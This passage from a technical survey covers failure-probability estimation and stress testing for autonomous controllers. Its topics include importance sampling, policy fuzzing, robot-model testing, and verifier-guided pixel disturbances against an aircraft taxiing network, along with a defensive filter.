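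Long runs make the importance weights more variable because each weight is a product over all time steps. If the proposal shifts the mean of Gaussian noise by 0.1σ at each of 200 steps, the weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of about 6. With a shift of 0.3σ, the variance is about 66 million.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, let the proposal depend on the current state, so that it can add noise only where noise matters. A neural network takes the state sₜ and outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian from which to draw the next disturbance xₜ. If d is the disturbance model for one step, the weight of a run is

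w = ∏ d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

The controller and the dynamics have the same probabilities under both distributions, so they cancel.

To train the network, the algorithm keeps a set of runs and repeatedly generates new ones from the current proposal. A new run replaces an old one with probability min(1, w̃′/w̃), where w̃′ is the new run's weight and w̃ is the old run's. The weights give near misses partial credit, because otherwise almost every early run would have a weight of zero. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make the runs in the set more probable. The final estimate uses every run generated during training but counts only true failures.

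On the pendulum, the trained network pushes the pendulum in the direction it already leans, so one proposal covers both modes. On the F-16, the network increases the error in the observed roll angle just before the controller starts to pull up, which delays the manoeuvre.

The researchers tested the method on four systems, again without neural-network controllers, using 50,000 runs per estimate and ten estimates per method. The table shows the average error as a share of the true failure probability. PG-AIS is an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to train its proposal distribution.

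| System | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

Plain Monte Carlo produces about one pendulum failure on average in 50,000 runs, and it would need roughly nine million runs to reduce its error to 6%. The "true" values are themselves estimates from ten million Monte Carlo runs. For the pendulum, those runs give about 200 failures and a standard error of 7%, so an error of 6% cannot be distinguished from the uncertainty in the reference value.

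The ten cross-entropy estimates for the pendulum agreed closely but were about half the true value, because the proposal distribution covered only one of the two directions in which the pendulum can fall. All ten estimates had the same error, so repeating the estimate would not have revealed it.

More recent work tries to avoid missing modes. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* addresses the instability that multiple modes cause. In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) train several generative models at once, with a term that pushes them apart so that they cover different modes. Their method is a general one for engineering reliability and does not target learned controllers.

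*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a defensive mixture, which draws a share α of the samples from a proposal aimed at failures and the rest from the original distribution. This keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − α). In the braking example, α = 0.5 would cap the weights at 2, and about seven of the 5,000 samples from the original distribution would land in the mode that the proposal missed.

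The cap also lets Dietrich and colleagues prove an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence for a finite number of samples. For a quadrotor with random starting states, a million samples gave a limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for ordinary sampling. The true value was about 1.37%. The gain was small partly because the proposal missed some failures, and because failures were common enough for ordinary sampling to find thousands of them.

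### Using the simulator's gradients

The lunar lander test with gradients, described earlier, is an example of model-based validation as inference. Delecki and colleagues treat the failure as something already observed and infer which disturbances could have caused it. A strict condition of failure has no useful gradient, so they score each run by

log p(x) + log N(Δ; 0, ε)

where Δ is the run's distance from failure and N is a Gaussian density with a small variance ε. The second term grows as a run approaches failure. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients to take long steps, then moves from one disturbance sequence to the next.

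They also tested the method on the pendulum with a neural-network policy, where 98% of the samples were failures, compared with 0.3% for plain Monte Carlo. However, the samples did not match the failure distribution well. The few failures from plain Monte Carlo are exact samples of that distribution, and their mean log-likelihood was −18.4, compared with −24.7 for the gradient-based method. The means for the two sides were −17.4 and −28.1, so about two thirds of the gradient-based method's failures must have been on the less likely side.

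A probable cause is that a chain of samples rarely crosses the safe region between two modes, so the number of samples in each mode depends on where the chains started. Starting many chains in different places helps find the modes, but doesn't show how probable each one is. The method also gives no direct estimate of μ.

### A runway detector for landing

When only a few inputs vary, a tester can map the whole failure region. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera. They varied the glide slope angle (1° to 7°) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles), and rendered each combination in X-Plane. The network failed if it detected no runway in an image that contained one.

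Their disturbance model, which they call the operational model, draws the angle from a Gaussian with a mean of 3° and a standard deviation of 0.5°. It draws the distance from the positive half of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 nautical mile, cut off at 4 nautical miles, so short distances are the most likely.

The method fits a Gaussian process to the images tested so far. This surrogate model predicts the probability of failure for every combination of angle and distance and also how uncertain the prediction is. Each round then tests three new points:

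- the point where the surrogate is most uncertain, with a preference for likely conditions;
- a point on the predicted boundary between success and failure, with the same preference at first;
- a random point from the predicted failure region, drawn in proportion to its probability under the operational model.

The preference for likely conditions fades over time, so the search eventually covers the rest of the input space. In a test with two separate failure regions and 90 samples, using all three rules together estimated the failure probability with an error of 3.6%. Sampling boundary points alone gave an error of 94%, because the search could settle on one region and miss the other.

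In 333 rounds, the runway detector failed on 571 of 999 images. Plain Monte Carlo would have found about six failures with the same number of images. To estimate the failure probability, Moss and colleagues laid a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two inputs and added up the operational probability of every point where the surrogate predicted failure. The estimate was 0.58%, and it had settled after just over 400 images. There is no independent value to compare it with, and it would omit any undiscovered failure region.

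The 0.58% rate is the probability that the detector misses the runway in one image. It can't be read as the probability of a failed landing because the test has no closed loop, so the aircraft doesn't respond to a detection and one image doesn't affect the next. The same rate could mean that the detector misses about one image in 172 on every approach, which a landing system could probably tolerate, or that it misses the runway in every image on 0.58% of approaches.

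### What the disturbance model contributes

Moss and colleagues emphasise that their estimate depends heavily on the operational model and suggest learning that model from flight data. Even a small change in the model can greatly change the estimate. Suppose that a detector fails only when the glide slope exceeds 4.5°, and that glide slopes are normally distributed with a mean of 3°. If the standard deviation is 0.5°, the detector fails in 0.13% of cases. Increasing the standard deviation to 0.6° raises the failure rate to 0.62%, nearly five times as high.

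Assumptions about how errors persist from one step to the next matter just as much. In the nine-step example, a correlation of 0.9 between successive errors raises the share of failing runs from 2.3% to 22%, even though each reading is as accurate as before. Running more simulations reduces the sampling error in a model's estimated failure rate, but cannot show which model is right.

Testers can check how much the estimated failure probability depends on the disturbance model without running new simulations. With importance sampling, they can keep the simulated runs and recompute the weights under a new disturbance model, as long as the original proposal distribution covered the runs that contribute to the new estimate. For the runway detector, the map of failures stays the same and only the probabilities on the grid change.

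## Searching over starting situations and environment settings

A controller can fail even if every observation is correct. To find such failures, testers choose the starting state and the environment's settings, such as gravity or pole length, before the run and then let it proceed undisturbed. For a pole on a cart, they might choose four numbers per run, compared with up to 300 in the crosswalk test.

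A new starting state puts a policy in a situation that its training may hardly have covered. The policy can choose badly there even with correct information, whereas sensor noise tests how it copes with false information. Because failure may be unavoidable from the chosen start, *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) counts a failure as a defect only if an optimal controller could complete the run safely from the same start.

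They also tested how isolated bad decisions affect a driving policy by forcing the steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames of 1,000 simulated runs, each 100 frames long. Forcing a single frame never led to a collision, and forcing half the frames led to one in only 11.5% of runs. By changing only the starting state, they found 164 collisions. The two results are hard to compare, because the first is a rate under random interference and the second is a count from a guided search. A search that chose the worst frames and directions, as AST would, could cause more collisions with the same number of forced frames. But the policy recovers from most brief errors, so a test that flags every wrong decision would report many that cause no accident.

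### Fuzzing a policy

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a program called a fuzzer feeds randomly altered inputs to other software until something crashes. The fuzzer keeps a collection of inputs, called seeds, and repeatedly picks one to change slightly at random, which is called a mutation. When fuzzing a policy, each seed is a starting state. A feedback signal determines which mutated seeds join the collection, and each seed's "energy" sets how often the fuzzer picks it.

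MDPFuzz keeps a mutated starting state if it lowers the total reward or leads the policy through unfamiliar states. It measures familiarity by estimating, with Gaussian mixture models, how likely those states are given everything it has seen. It mutates a seed more often if small changes to that seed strongly affect the policy's behaviour. Pang and colleagues tested five learned models for driving, aircraft collision avoidance and games. In 12-hour runs they found 598 failures, meaning crashes such as collisions, with more than 80 for each model.

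CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, measures novelty with two small neural networks:

E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

CureFuzz uses two neural networks to detect unfamiliar states. Network T has random weights that never change, and network P learns to reproduce T's output on the states that occur during testing. P's error is small near states it has trained on and usually larger elsewhere, so a large error marks an unfamiliar state. CureFuzz averages the error over a whole run and gives more energy to seeds with a high average or a high estimated chance of a crash. It counts a run with low reward as a failure only if something catastrophic happens.

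It is unclear how much the search for novelty helps. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) compared MDPFuzz with a version without the mixture models, and the simpler version did better in most cases.

### Starting with the hardest tasks

Both fuzzers also use reward as a guide, which works poorly on well-trained policies. In Cart Pole, the standard pole-balancing task, every successful run earns 500 points, whether the pole barely moved or nearly fell. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) proposes using knowledge of the task instead. Its method, Prior Random Testing, first tries the starts that should be hardest, then spreads the remaining tests evenly.

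The method places each new test as far as possible from the nearest earlier one. Suppose the values tried so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next value is at or near 1, which is 0.3 away from the nearest test, while the midpoint between 0.3 and 0.7 is only 0.2 away. With several inputs, the method sets one at a time and considers only earlier tests that have similar values for the inputs already set.

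This rule tests the edges of the range early. In Cart Pole the edges are also the hardest starts, since the cart is far from the centre and the pole is already falling. But in Mountain Car, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, the hardest start should be at rest in the valley. Lin and colleagues therefore remap the range so that the early tests land in the middle.

They trained one policy for each of four simulated tasks and kept only policies that failed in fewer than 500 of 100,000 random tests. They also checked that the hardest starts were solvable. The table shows the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

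| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |

Lin and colleagues report that, on every task, their method finds a failure with less than half as many tests as random testing. On Humanoid, a walking robot with 47 starting values, the measured reduction is 58%, but this is probably an overestimate. At 112 failures per 100,000 tests, random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find one, which would make the reduction 41%. The method's advantage over CureFuzz on this task was not statistically significant. MDPFuzz ran on Humanoid without its mixture models because they took about 553 seconds to analyse a single test.

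MDPFuzz needed the fewest tests on Mountain Car. The failing starts lay to one side of the expected spot, and low rewards around them led the fuzzer there. However, both fuzzers first needed 2,000 successful runs, which the table appears to leave out. At these failure rates, 2,000 random starts would include about one failure on Mountain Car and four or five on Cart Pole, so a tester who wanted only one failure might have found it before the fuzzing began.

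### Easier tasks and multiple agents

A policy that solves a hard task may still fail an easier one. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 such cases on Cart Pole, where a policy balanced the pole from one start but failed when the pole's initial angle was reduced. This is a good reason to spread some tests evenly across the range of starts instead of trying only the hardest ones.

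Gimitest is an open-source tool for running many kinds of test on the same policy. It adds the tester's code before and after reset and step, the functions that start and advance a run in most reinforcement learning simulators. This code can set the starting state, change gravity, alter observations or record the run. The tool can't yet run tests in parallel, and its developers haven't tried it with external simulators such as the driving simulator CARLA.

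Gross and colleagues compared three ways of searching for failures in a publicly available Lunar Lander policy by varying the initial push on the spacecraft. An evolutionary search and a simplified MDPFuzz found specific clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe after a push downwards and to the right. A map of failures therefore depends partly on which initial pushes the search tested.

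Gimitest also handles several policies in one environment. In Connect Four, Gross and colleagues fixed the first player's opening move and tested a trained second player, which won against openings in columns 0, 3, 4 and 6 and lost against openings in columns 1, 2 and 5. All three losses were avoidable, since Connect Four is a solved game in which the second player, with perfect play, can win against openings in columns 1 and 5 and draw against column 2.

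### Runs that succeed but could go better

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, also look for runs where a policy earns less reward than it could. Since the best possible reward is usually unknown, their tool, Delta, compares the policy with a second one, called the challenger. CureFuzz first tests the original policy for two hours, and Delta records every run. Delta then trains the challenger on these recordings using offline reinforcement learning, which requires no further simulation. In a second two-hour search, Delta runs both policies from the same starts and reports a defect wherever the challenger earns more.

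Across five environments and five repetitions, Delta found an average of 2,518 defects per environment, 50.2% more than the best competing fuzzer with the same challenger.

Many of these defects may be trivial, because any difference in reward counts as one. On MountainCar, the challenger only has to reach the hilltop one step sooner. Its average reward was −128.2, compared with −129.8 for the original policy, so the two are about equally good and each probably beats the other from many starts.

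The number of distinct defects also depends on how testers group them. The 3,752 defects on MountainCar occupied 58 cells of a grid over the starting states, but formed only three or four groups when He and colleagues clustered the runs by behaviour. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, 1,739 defects formed 1,030, 94 or 57 groups, depending on how similar two runs had to be to share a group.

When the simulation includes random wind, one run per policy is not enough, so Delta runs each policy five times from every start and reports a defect if a statistical test gives p < 0.05. It reported 88 defects on Hopper this way, but at that threshold, up to one in 20 starts where the policies are equally good would count as a defect by chance.

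### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs robot movements. Its starting situation includes the objects, their positions and the wording of the instruction. An existing tool, VLATest, generates such situations at random. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) selects from these the ones that the model's training data seems to support least.

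They take the vector that the model computes just before it produces an action, which combines the image and the instruction. The cosine distance d between this vector and those of training examples identifies the nearest examples. VLAMotor then calculates how strongly these neighbours support the model's chosen action â:

S = Σ wⱼ k(â, aⱼ),  wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ/τ)

Here aⱼ is the action in neighbour j, k measures how well it matches â, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Tests with low support get priority, and a second step removes tests whose vectors are close together.

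The score mainly reflects whether the nearest examples agree with the chosen action, although Liao and colleagues describe it as a measure of distance from the training data. The weights add up to one, so moving a test equally far from all its neighbours leaves the score unchanged.

The tested model computes the vector from an image, and testers use it only to compare situations. This also makes it different from an image generator's latent variables, which testers choose to make the generator draw a different picture of the same physical state. VLAMotor is not a black-box method because it needs the model's internals and training data.

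Liao and colleagues used VLAMotor to test the models RT-1-X, OpenVLA and π0.5 on four tasks, such as picking up an object, with 100 tests per task and model. The models failed in 1,108 of 1,200 tests (92.3%). Most of these failures come from the models' weakness in these scenes, since random VLATest scenes caused RT-1-X and OpenVLA to fail in 83.6% of tests, compared with 90.4% for VLAMotor. VLAMotor's selection had a larger effect on variety, raising a measure of trajectory coverage from 63.8% to 82.7%.

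VLAMotor also uses the failures for training. A vision-language model plans corrections from a library of 16 skills, such as retrying a grasp, and the simulator checks whether they work. After fine-tuning on the successful runs, the three models completed 683 of 1,200 new tests, compared with 92 of the original 1,200. On a real robot arm, π0.5 completed none of 80 tasks before this training and 46 afterwards. However, π0.5 may have failed every task at first because it was unfamiliar with the set-up, and Liao and colleagues did not compare their training data with the same number of ordinary demonstrations.

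### Failure counts, risk and repair

Most of these methods don't assign probabilities to starting situations, so the number of failures they find does not estimate risk. The Delta study shows how much the failure count and the risk can differ. The first column of the table gives the success rate over 100 ordinary runs, and the other columns give average numbers of failures. The repair was to fine-tune each policy on the runs in which the challenger had done better.

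| Environment | Ordinary success rate | CureFuzz before repair | Same starts after repair | New CureFuzz search after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 97% | 77.4 | 0 | 0 |
| MountainCar | 99% | 167.2 | 0 | 37.4 |
| Acrobot | 93% | 1,183.6 | 118.2 | 265.0 |
| Hopper | 97% | 154.4 | 40.0 | 106.2 |
| Walker2D | 95% | 251.8 | 5.6 | 105.0 |

CureFuzz found more than twice as many failures on MountainCar as on CartPole, although the MountainCar policy failed in one of 100 ordinary runs and the CartPole policy in three. A hundred runs are too few to establish which policy fails more often, nor can this be inferred from the fuzzing counts, which depend on how many runs fit into two hours, how often the fuzzer returns to the same group of failures, and how failure is defined. On Acrobot, a swinging two-link pendulum, a run counted as a failure if it took more than 100 steps, which is slow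 but not catastrophic.

Even the rates from random testing apply only to the chosen range of starts. Lin and colleagues' Cart Pole policy failed in 0.226% of random tests, but the starts were spread evenly over a range the team had chosen. To estimate a failure probability, testers need a distribution of the starts that occur in use. They can't easily add importance weights to a fuzzer's results afterwards, because fuzzers don't usually record how likely they were to generate each start.

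Engineers can use the failures to guide repairs without knowing how likely each one is. They can replay each failing start, then repeat the search with the same budget to see whether a repair helped. Retesting only the known failures overstates the improvement. On Walker2D, known failures fell by 98%, but a new search found only 58% fewer failures than before. On Hopper, the reductions were 74% and 31%. Average reward in ordinary runs rose in all five environments, so the repairs did not seem to make the policies worse at their usual tasks.

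## Disturbing camera images pixel by pixel in aircraft taxiing

A search algorithm has far more possible disturbances to choose from in a camera image than in a starting state or a few sensor readings. The small taxiing network takes 128 grey pixels as input. Even if each pixel could only become slightly brighter or slightly darker, every image would have 2¹²⁸ possible disturbances, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Tree search has to try a disturbance in the simulator to learn its value, so it can't cover a useful share of them.

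In their 2020 stress test of the taxiing task, Julian and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the choice into two steps. The searcher picks only a number δ, whose size limits how much any pixel may change. A network verifier called Marabou then finds the disturbance within that limit that most increases the rudder command if δ is positive, or most decreases it if δ is negative. If the searcher can choose only between +δ and −δ, a run of 26 images has about 67 million possible sequences, and tree search can concentrate on the promising ones.

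### Finding the worst disturbance within a bound

The last layer of the perception network and the rudder law are both linear, so Julian and colleagues merged them into one function f that maps an image to a rudder command. For an image x, the task is then

maximise f(x + x̃) − f(x), subject to ‖x̃‖∞ ≤ δ

Marabou can't solve this directly, because it only settles yes-or-no questions. For a given ε, it either finds a disturbance within the bound that raises the command by at least ε (SAT) or proves that none exists (UNSAT). The algorithm therefore closes in on the largest achievable ε:

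1. Start with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit that no disturbance can reach. If the tester has no such limit, raise a guess until Marabou returns UNSAT.
2. Place N evenly spaced values of ε between the limits and run a query for each of them in parallel.
3. Make the largest value with a SAT result the new lower limit, and the smallest value with an UNSAT result the new upper limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gap between the limits is within a chosen tolerance, then return the disturbance that Marabou found for the lower limit.

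Each round shrinks the gap by a factor of N + 1. Julian and colleagues used ten queries per round and a tolerance of 0.003. If the upper limit starts at 0.3, the gap falls to 0.027 after one round and 0.0025 after two. Ordinary bisection, with one query per round, would need seven rounds. The tolerance is small in practice, since a 0.2 m error in the network's estimate of the aircraft's position changes the rudder command by the same amount.

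With only 32 ReLUs, the network is small enough for fast queries. Sixteen are in the first layer, which applies eight filters to each half of the image, and the other two layers have eight each. The preprocessing fixes the mean brightness at 0.5, so a disturbance can't brighten some pixels without darkening others.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the attack in a similar way for reinforcement learning policies in general. A learner picks the direction in which to push the policy's choice of action, and a solver computes the altered observation that pushes it furthest that way. They prove that, for a fixed limit on the size of each disturbance, some strongest attack always pushes as far as the limit allows, so the learner only has to choose the directions. This takes planning, because an attack that makes each single action as bad as possible is "myopic"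 and can miss a sequence of milder mistakes that leads the policy into a trap.

A rudder command can move only left or right, so planning a taxiing failure mostly means deciding when to push it each way. Unlike Sun and colleagues' attacker, the taxiing search can also use a weaker push if that makes the whole run more likely.

### Failures in the taxiing loop

The 400 runs without disturbances covered four cloud conditions and random times between 9 am and 3 pm. The aircraft started up to 5 m from the centreline and up to 20° off the runway's direction. After 20 seconds, it was 0.287 m from the centreline on average and 1.015 m at most, and its heading error was below 2° in every run.

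The stress test used tree search. Each run started with the aircraft near the centreline and used one image per second. A run ended safely once the aircraft had travelled 200 m down the runway, which takes at least 40 images at 5 m/s. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The searcher's choices are evenly spaced between the largest negative and the largest positive δ, so it can leave an image undisturbed when it has three choices but not when it has two. The table shows the results.

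| Search | Choices per image | Largest δ | Steps to failure | Mean size of δ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 | 0.020 | no failure | – | – |
| | 2 | 0.027 | no failure | – | – |
| | 2 | 0.028 | 26 | 0.028 | −125.8 |
| | 2 | 0.029 | 24 | 0.029 | −123.0 |
| | 2 | 0.035 | 21 | 0.035 | −147.9 |
| | 2 | 0.040 | 11 | 0.040 | −98.1 |
| | 3 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.030 | −215.9 |
| | 4 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.031 | −213.9 |
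| | 6 | 0.035 | 46 | 0.028 | −249.5 |
| Q-learning | 2 | 0.035 | 28 | 0.035 | −197.2 |
| | 4 | 0.035 | 39 | 0.033 | −252.9 |
| | 6 | 0.035 | 27 | 0.032 | −166.7 |

A bound of 0.028 is about seven of the 255 steps between black and white on an ordinary computer screen. At 0.020, the aircraft never got more than 5 m from the centreline. At 0.040, disturbing every image to push the rudder command in the same direction was enough to send the aircraft off the left side.

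At 0.035, a constant push to the left did not take the aircraft off the runway, but the search found a less obvious failure by steering the aircraft right first and then sharply left across the centreline. With six choices per image, the aircraft swung from side to side, going further each time until it left the runway. A test that applied the worst disturbance for each image without planning ahead would have missed both failures.

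Finding no failure at 0.027 does not prove the aircraft safe at that bound, because tree search tries only some of the possible sequences. Marabou proves, to within the tolerance, only how far disturbing one image can move the rudder command. To save time, Julian and colleagues also estimated the outcomes of many runs from stored simulations. The threshold applies to one starting point, with the painted lines at one particular distance ahead.

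Tree search can miss more likely failures when it has more disturbances to choose from. Every search with a largest δ of 0.035 could choose +0.035 and −0.035, so all the tree searches at that bound could have found the 21-step failure. Yet those with three, four or six choices returned much less likely failures. The three-choice run, for example, must have used the full disturbance on 30 images and none on the other five. Julian and colleagues explain that with a larger set of choices, tree search uses more of its trials on weak disturbances, which seldom lead to failure.

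Q-learning found less likely failures than tree search when there were two or four choices, but a more likely one when there were six. It may work better with more choices because it generalises between similar states, although the study reports only one result per setting. On a six-core desktop computer, tree search took 1 to 6 hours and Q-learning took 24 to 36 hours, but the Q-learning policy covered every start within 5 m and 20° of the centreline.

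To check whether the verifier was necessary, Julian and colleagues replaced it with random sampling. For each image, they drew 5,000 random disturbances within the bound and kept the one that changed the rudder command most. This took about as long as running Marabou. With a bound of 0.035, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline under these disturbances.

Random sampling does so badly because the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out. Suppose that all 128 pixels affect the rudder command equally strongly, some raising it and some lowering it. The worst disturbance sets every pixel to its limit in the harmful direction, and even the best of 5,000 uniform random samples achieves only about a fifth of that effect. Random sampling is therefore a weak baseline. An attack that follows the network's gradient would have been harder to beat, but the 2020 study doesn't include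 one.

### What the log-likelihood measures

Julian and colleagues give each disturbance a likelihood that depends only on its bound, p(a) = N(δ | 0, σ²), so small changes are more likely than large ones. The published scores match σ = 0.01 and a score per image of

−0.919 − z²/2,  z = δ/0.01

At δ = 0.028, z is 2.8 and each image scores −4.84, for a total of −125.8 over 26 images. At δ = 0.040, z is 4 and each image scores −8.92, for a total of −98.1 over 11 images. The shorter run scores better because the larger disturbance less than doubles the penalty per image but needs fewer than half as many images. When the searcher has only two choices, every image scores the same, so the most likely failure is the shortest one.

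The comparison between the two runs depends on the units of the probability density, a problem described earlier. The constant −0.919 applies to a density measured in standard deviations. The formula is written in pixel values, and in those units the density also contains a factor of 1/σ, which adds 4.6 to each image's score. With that factor, the 26-step run would score −6.1 and the 11-step run −47.5, so the longer run would appear more likely.

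Adding 15 undisturbed images to the shorter run makes the comparison fairer, because both runs then have the same length. The constants cancel, leaving a total penalty of 88.0 for the shorter run and 101.9 for the longer one. The shorter run still scores better, but by about 14 instead of 28. Another way to avoid the problem is to calculate the probability of a δ at least this large occurring by chance in every image. This is about 10⁻⁴⁶ for the 11-step run and 10⁻⁶⁰ for the 26-step run, so neither failure would ever happen in practice under this noise model.

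A bigger weakness is that the score ignores how many pixels change. An image scores −4.84 whether one pixel or all 128 are altered by 0.028. If each pixel instead had independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, an image with one pixel altered by 0.028 would score about −121, a typical noisy image about −182, and an image with all 128 pixels altered that much about −619. These figures are illustrative and don't come from the study.

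The verifier's disturbances are probably much closer to the −619 case. When a disturbance is small enough for the network to respond linearly, moving nearly every pixel to its limit has the largest effect. Under independent noise, at least one of the 128 pixels would change by more than 0.028 in about 48% of images. But the pixels would almost never all change this much by chance, with every change moving the rudder the same way.

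Independent noise is also unrealistic for a runway, where a shadow, a wet patch or worn paint changes many neighbouring pixels together and stays in view for several seconds. The verifier's pattern could be far more likely than −619 implies if it resembles such a change, or even less likely if it resembles nothing that occurs on a runway. To find out which, a tester needs a disturbance model of how pixels change together, within an image and from one image to the next.

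The "most likely" failure in this study is therefore only the best-scoring one that the search found among disturbances that Marabou had already made as harmful as possible. The score depends on the size of the largest pixel change and the number of images. The threshold between 0.027 and 0.028 is easier to interpret because it measures how much deliberate interference the controller withstood from one starting point, without requiring any probabilities.

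The threshold might be different for other kinds of disturbance. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used a verifier to test a network that Airbus is developing, one image at a time. They found the network considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Noise can alter each pixel separately, whereas a change in brightness alters them all together, so there are far fewer possible altered images in which a verifier could find a harmful one.

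### The gaps between the centreline dashes

A failure is useful, however unlikely it is, if it exposes a weakness that engineers can fix. Julian and colleagues noticed in the images from the 21-step failure that the aircraft crossed the centreline at 14 and 15 seconds, in a gap between two painted dashes. With the same bound of 0.035, Marabou could move the rudder command much further in these two images than in earlier ones. The network seemed to be more sensitive to disturbances where no dash was nearby.

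They tested this explanation by running the same disturbance policy from other points along the runway, which changed where the aircraft crossed the centreline relative to the dashes. When the aircraft crossed in a gap between dashes, it reached the edge of the runway. In the other runs, it stayed on the runway.

This is good evidence that the gaps mattered to this failure. It doesn't show that the aircraft is safe when it crosses a dash, because the policy came from a search from one starting point. A new search from each of the other points might have found a different way off the runway.

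The edge lines also seemed to matter. To see what a disturbed image might look like at full size, Julian and colleagues adjusted the brightness of the original picture until it shrank to the disturbed 8-by-16 version. In the resulting pictures, the runway's edge lines were too dark to make out easily. Many different pictures shrink to the same small image, so each result is only one possibility. But the darkened edge lines fit the rest of the evidence, since a network probably relies more on the edges when no centreline dash is visible.

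These findings suggest repairs such as adding training images from the gaps. Julian and colleagues also propose studying a second camera on the left wing and testing with larger, more natural disturbances, such as skid marks and reflective puddles. A local robustness check on a few validation images could have missed the weakness if none of the images came from a gap.

### Gradient attacks and a filter against them

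Later work on the same task shows that a tester can find failures without a verifier. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) attacked a later version of the small taxiing network using projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly changes the pixels to move the network's estimate towards a chosen false value, and brings any pixel that exceeds the bound back to it. Changes within a bound of 0.021 were enough to drive the aircraft off the runway.

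This is lower than the 0.028 in the 2020 study, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 2026 simulation updates the aircraft every 0.1 seconds instead of once a second, uses a different control law, and adds small disturbances to the aircraft's motion. The verifier proves how close each disturbance is to the worst one possible, whereas a gradient attack can get stuck on a weaker one with no sign that a stronger one exists.

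Rober and colleagues use a network verifier for defence instead. At each time step, their filter takes the camera image, which may have been altered by up to the bound, and calculates the range of positions and headings that the network could have estimated from the original image. It widens this range by the network's normal error. If the usual steering command is safe for every state in the range, the filter keeps it. Otherwise, it picks the command that gives the best outcome for the worst state in the range.

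With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway under the same attack, as did all 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the disturbed images. At one point the range of possible positions extended beyond the states from which safety can be guaranteed, and the filter responded with a full right turn. The calculation took 0.032 seconds per step, well within the 0.1 seconds available. The guarantee assumes that the attack stays within the bound, that the network's normal error is no larger than expected, and that the range of possible states doesn't become too wide.

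*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* bounds the errors in the estimated position and heading and leaves out the image. When the bounds cover 99.68% of the errors on test images, an aircraft that starts on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds under any errors within them, but when they cover 99.7%, the worst combination of errors can drive it off. The test images were undisturbed, so these percentages don't show how large an error a deliberate change to the pixels could cause.

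### Random noise and disturbances that stay in place

Random pixel noise has much less effect than a disturbance chosen by a verifier or a gradient attack. In *SAVER*, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) added independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 50 to every pixel of the reduced taxiing image. If the pixel values run from 0 to 255, the standard deviation is about seven grey levels, close to the 0.028 bound in the 2020 test.

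The aircraft started 5 m from the centreline with a heading of 10°, and had to be within 1 m of the centreline after another 100 m of taxiing, with a probability of at least 90%. It did not meet this requirement in a test of 381 runs, which took two hours. The limit would have to be about 1.9 m for 90% of the runs to pass.

So the noise made the aircraft less precise but left it far from the edge of the runway. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues give no results without noise for comparison, and some of the remaining distance may come from the difficult start. Their sample size also guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, only that the measured share of successful runs is within 10 percentage points of the true share.

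Unlike a verifier's disturbance, which changes with every image, dirt on a lens stays in the same place. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) looks for fixed patterns that mislead a small rover's steering network in many different images. Each pattern consists of a few circular patches of noise. The search tries to change the steering as much as possible while altering as few pixels as possible, whereas the score in the taxiing study does not count changed pixels.

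The search works on a small set of representative images and places more patches where the network's output is most sensitive. Sohail and colleagues then ran the patterns in a simulated closed loop. The median success rate was 50% when the search used a single image, 57.5% when it used several, and 70% when it also used sensitivity to place the patches.

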